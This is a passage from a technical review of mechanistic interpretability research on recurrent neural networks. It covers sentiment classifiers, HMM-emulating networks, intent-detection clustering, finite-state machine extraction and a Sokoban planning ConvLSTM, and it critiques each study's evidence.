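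Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then removed these two directions from the state at every step. As they expected, this disrupted how the network handled modifiers but not how it added up sentiment. They also ran a smaller experiment, this time with a control, on the GRU's starting state, which lies off the line at a point where it strengthens the words that follow, much as "extremely" does. Removing this offset lowered the GRU's test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 correct answers, while removing two random directions made no difference.

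Words near the end of a review also received extra weight, because part of each word's effect faded over about 50 words. This may be related to Donnelly and Roegiest's finding that a few added words could reverse the predictions of sentiment classifiers, although the classifiers they tested used a different network. The extra weight had a tiny effect on the GRU's accuracy. Adding 50 blank tokens to each review, so that this weight could fade, lowered test accuracy by 0.05 points.

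The researchers also added fading modifiers to a bag of words, with extra weights for the beginnings and ends of reviews. On Yelp, this raised its accuracy from 93.57% to 95.63%, recovering about 90% of the GRU's advantage. On IMDB, this model reached 90.75%, which beat the GRU but closed only about 60% of the gap between the original bag of words and the LSTM. It therefore does the task nearly as well, but showing that it works like the GRU would require checking whether the two make the same mistakes.

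Gates seem to matter more for handling "not" than for adding up words. All three gated designs responded differently to "awesome" and "awful" after "not", while the plain network hardly did. But the researchers didn't trace the effect to particular gates. They explain "not good" by saying that "not" moved the state in a certain direction, and the gates are one of the things that determine how the network responds from there.

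### Random switching without gates

Analyzing fixed points can also miss the mechanism. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained plain recurrent networks to imitate hidden Markov models, which switch at random between a few hidden states that each favor different outputs. The networks, which had 150 units in the main analysis, received random noise as input. Without noise, the activity always settled at the same fixed point, rather than at a different one for each hidden state. When the noise was present, the activity circled between slow regions that corresponded to different outputs.

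In the network that imitated a two-state model, the researchers traced the switching to two groups of three units, which they called "kick neurons". Two larger populations accumulated noise until it pushed one of these groups over its threshold, and that group then drove the activity into the other region. Silencing the kick neurons kept the activity in its current region, as did cutting off the noise to the populations that fed them. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the state overshoot its target. The same manipulations on other units did not disrupt the switching.

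These interventions support the account better than a measure of fit could, because the researchers predicted what each group of units does and then changed that group. But the task is artificial, and the network has no gates in the LSTM sense, since the paper's "transition gate" is the threshold of an ordinary unit. The study shows that researchers can recover a mechanism down to single units in a network without such gates.

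### Clusters for users' intents

*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) studied networks that recognize what a user wants, such as playing music or hearing the weather forecast. It trained LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks, mostly with 10 to 20 units, on SNIPS, a dataset with seven equally common intents. As a network read a sentence, its state moved outward from the starting point and ended in one of seven clusters, one for each intent. The output weights for each intent pointed towards the matching cluster.

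The clusters are not simply stable fixed points, where the network's state stops changing. A GRU with 16 units had only three such points for the seven intents, so most intents had none of their own. Plain networks, which have no gates, formed similar clusters, so this account doesn't depend on gates either.

The results were less clear on ATIS, a set of airline queries in which almost three quarters of the sentences ask about flights. A GRU with 64 units classified 93.7% of the sentences correctly but did badly on rare intents. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues compared its F1 scores with two geometric measures. Separation runs from -1 to 1 and is high if sentences with the same intent have final states that are close together and far from those of other intents. Alignment is 1 if the output weights for an intent point exactly at the center of its final states.

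| Intent | Training sentences | F1 | Separation | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 3,666 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Aircraft | 81 | 0.71 | -0.13 | 0.91 |
| Flight number | 12 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Meal | 6 | 0.00 | -0.21 | 0.38 |

The researchers conclude that the GRU grouped the flight-number sentences properly but failed to connect the group to the right output, and that it never formed a group for meals. The distinction is useful because the two failures need different repairs. But the evidence is thin, since the test set had only eight sentences about flight numbers and six about meals. Alignment is also bound to track accuracy to some extent, because the output layer picks the intent whose weights best match the final state. The study changed nothing inside the network, so a more direct test of the diagnosis would be to turn the flight-number weights towards their cluster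 and measure F1 again.

### Clustering states into a finite-state machine

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them at each symbol. This one checks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains three 0s in a row:

```
state          next state on 0     next state on 1
no zeros       one zero            no zeros
one zero       two zeros           no zeros
two zeros      found               no zeros
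found          found               found
```

If a recurrent network behaved like a small state machine, every decision could be explained by a path through the machine's transition table. A person can follow such a machine by hand, so it is simulatable in Lipton's sense.

*Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN* describes how to extract machines by clustering. The researchers recorded a network's hidden states on many strings, grouped nearby states into clusters and treated each cluster as one state of the machine. For each cluster and symbol, they kept only the most frequent transition. They applied this to networks with three layers of 10 units, including the minimal gated unit (MGU), which has a single gate.

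The four-state machine above solves the three-zeros task perfectly. The extracted machines needed far more states to reach even 70% accuracy:

| Network | Gates | Average number of clusters needed for 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MGU | 1 | 13.6 |
| LSTM | 3 | 31.8 |
| Plain recurrent network | 0 | 72.2 |
| GRU | 2 | 159.4 |

Three of the five GRU runs never reached 70% with up to 200 clusters, and the average counts each of these as 201. Part of the difficulty is that the networks hadn't learned the task perfectly. Clustering also adds errors, because nearby states can lead to different answers later, and dropping the rarer transitions loses information. The researchers conclude that a network should have gates, but as few as possible. The table supports preferring the MGU, but the LSTM did better than the GRU despite having more gates.

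On film reviews, the researchers used machines with only two states, which did better than larger ones. Words such as "wonderful" and "spectacular" typically moved the machine into the accepting state. The machines agreed with the LSTM on about 75% of the test reviews, compared with roughly 50% for guessing, even though the researchers had built them from those same reviews. That agreement is much too low for the machines to replace networks where lives are at stake, as the researchers suggest they could. A two-state machine also can't add up evidence. It stores only its current state, so one favorable word at the end can outweigh ten complaints, whereas a position on a line records how strong the complaints were.

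*Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences* (Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre, 2019) clustered the states of an LSTM with eight memory cells that had learned artificial grammars. With more than 50 clusters, the resulting machines accepted 70% to 100% of valid sequences. The paper compared the machines with the grammar rather than with the LSTM's own answers, so these scores don't measure how faithful the machines are to the LSTM. A machine that accepted every sequence would score 100%.

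### Extraction by queries

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes a method that does not require choosing the number of clusters in advance. A classical algorithm, L*, submits strings to the network and builds the smallest machine that fits the network's classifications. A second procedure divides the network's state space into regions, beginning with one, and compares this rough map with the machine. If the map and the machine classify a string differently, the procedure checks the string against the network. It then returns the string to L* as a counterexample if the machine was wrong, or splits a region if the map was wrong. The process ends when the map and the machine match or time runs out. Every state in the final machine is there because some actual string required it.

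The researchers first trained two-layer GRUs with 50 to 500 units on languages that a ten-state machine can recognize. The extracted machines agreed with the GRUs on at least 99.8% of random strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols. In 36 of 54 experiments on GRUs and LSTMs, the extraction recovered exactly the language that the network had been trained on. In one LSTM run, it stopped too early, at a two-state machine that matched the network poorly.

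High agreement on random strings can be misleading. In a language of balanced brackets, nearly all random strings are unbalanced, so a machine that rejects almost everything looks accurate. Weiss and colleagues also measured agreement on training strings, many of them balanced. For a GRU and an LSTM with 50 units per layer, their machines agreed with the networks on 99.98% of these strings. When they looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, agreement was 87.1% for the GRU and 94.2% for the LSTM.

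The bracket example also shows a limit of the whole approach, which is that no finite machine can handle every depth of nesting, because it would need a separate state for each number of open brackets. Each new counterexample added one more level that the machine could handle, and the final machines handled eight. A counter that adds one for an opening bracket and subtracts one for a closing bracket works at any depth. Where a network counts, as the one-unit LSTM of Merrill and colleagues does, the short explanation is a counter, and a finite machine can match it only up to some depth. The bracket GRU hadn't learned to count perfectly, since it accepted an unbalanced string that was one of the counterexamples.

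Extraction failed on an LSTM trained to recognize simple email addresses, but the attempt exposed errors that the test set had missed. The LSTM had classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, yet within seconds the method found that it also accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", which have no @ sign. After three minutes, L* had built a machine with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings, and the process never finished. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine could describe what this LSTM had learned.

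L* uses only the network's answers, not its gate values, so it would extract the same machine from Hao's counter and automaton networks even though they have opposite forget gates. An extracted machine can therefore predict a network's decisions very accurately without showing how the network stores or updates its memory.

### A planning network for Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto goal squares but can't pull them, so a careless move can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partially reverse-engineers a convolutional LSTM that learned the game from rewards, without being given a model of how moves change the board. The network's hidden state is a stack of grids, called channels, each laid out like the board. The network updates each square from the squares around it, using small tables of weights called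 kernels.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that certain channels hold the network's planned moves. Activity at a square in one of these "path channels" represents a future move there. The kernels between these channels encode how each action changes a position, and they extend a plan one step at a time. If a box is five squares to the left of its goal, one chain of planned pushes grows rightwards from the box and another grows backwards from the goal until the two meet and form a path.

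If a wall blocks the way, the channels receive negative values there. The same kernels carry these values back along the chain and erase its last few steps, which lets another route develop. This is a form of backtracking, which programmers usually have to write into a planning algorithm by hand.

An explanation this specific can be proved wrong, because if it is correct, writing a different path into the channels should change the moves that follow. Like the account of the number units, it identifies what is stored, where, and which weights update it. But the abstract describes the algorithm in terms of channels and kernels and doesn't mention gates. So even in a gated network, the useful concepts for explaining a plan were positions, moves and the connections between them.

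### Tokens stored by size

Many of these methods assume that a network stores each piece of information along its own direction in the state. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) gives a counterexample. The researchers trained GRUs to memorize a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 units, stored tokens from different positions along the same directions and distinguished the positions by magnitude, like the layers of an onion.

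A made-up GRU with two units shows why this is hard to detect. Its candidate is (1, 0) for token A and (0, 1) for token B. The update gate is 1 at the first token and 0.1 at the second, so the second token replaces only a tenth of the state:

| Sequence | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A A | 1.0 | 0 |
| A B | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B A | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B B | 0 | 1.0 |

A linear probe can recover the first token, which is A whenever unit 1 is above 0.5. But the second token alternates between A and B as unit 1 falls from 1.0 to 0, so no single cut-off separates the As from the Bs. Unit 2 adds no information because the two units always sum to 1. A linear probe can therefore classify the second token correctly in at most three of the four sequences, even though each sequence produces a different state. Recovering the second token takes two steps, first identifying the first token and subtracting its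 0.9, then checking which unit holds the remaining 0.1.

The paper points out that causal analyses typically intervene only on linear representations. Giulianelli and colleagues' correction and the removal experiments on BERT both did this. In the made-up GRU, the gate values are part of the solution because they set the scale of each token. Someone who knew these values could work out how to read the state, but they are the same for all four sequences, so they don't reveal which tokens the state holds.

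GRUs with 128, 512 and 1,024 units stored the tokens in separate directions for each position, although the researchers note that this result is also compatible with an onion-like mechanism. The smaller networks were therefore harder to read with linear methods.
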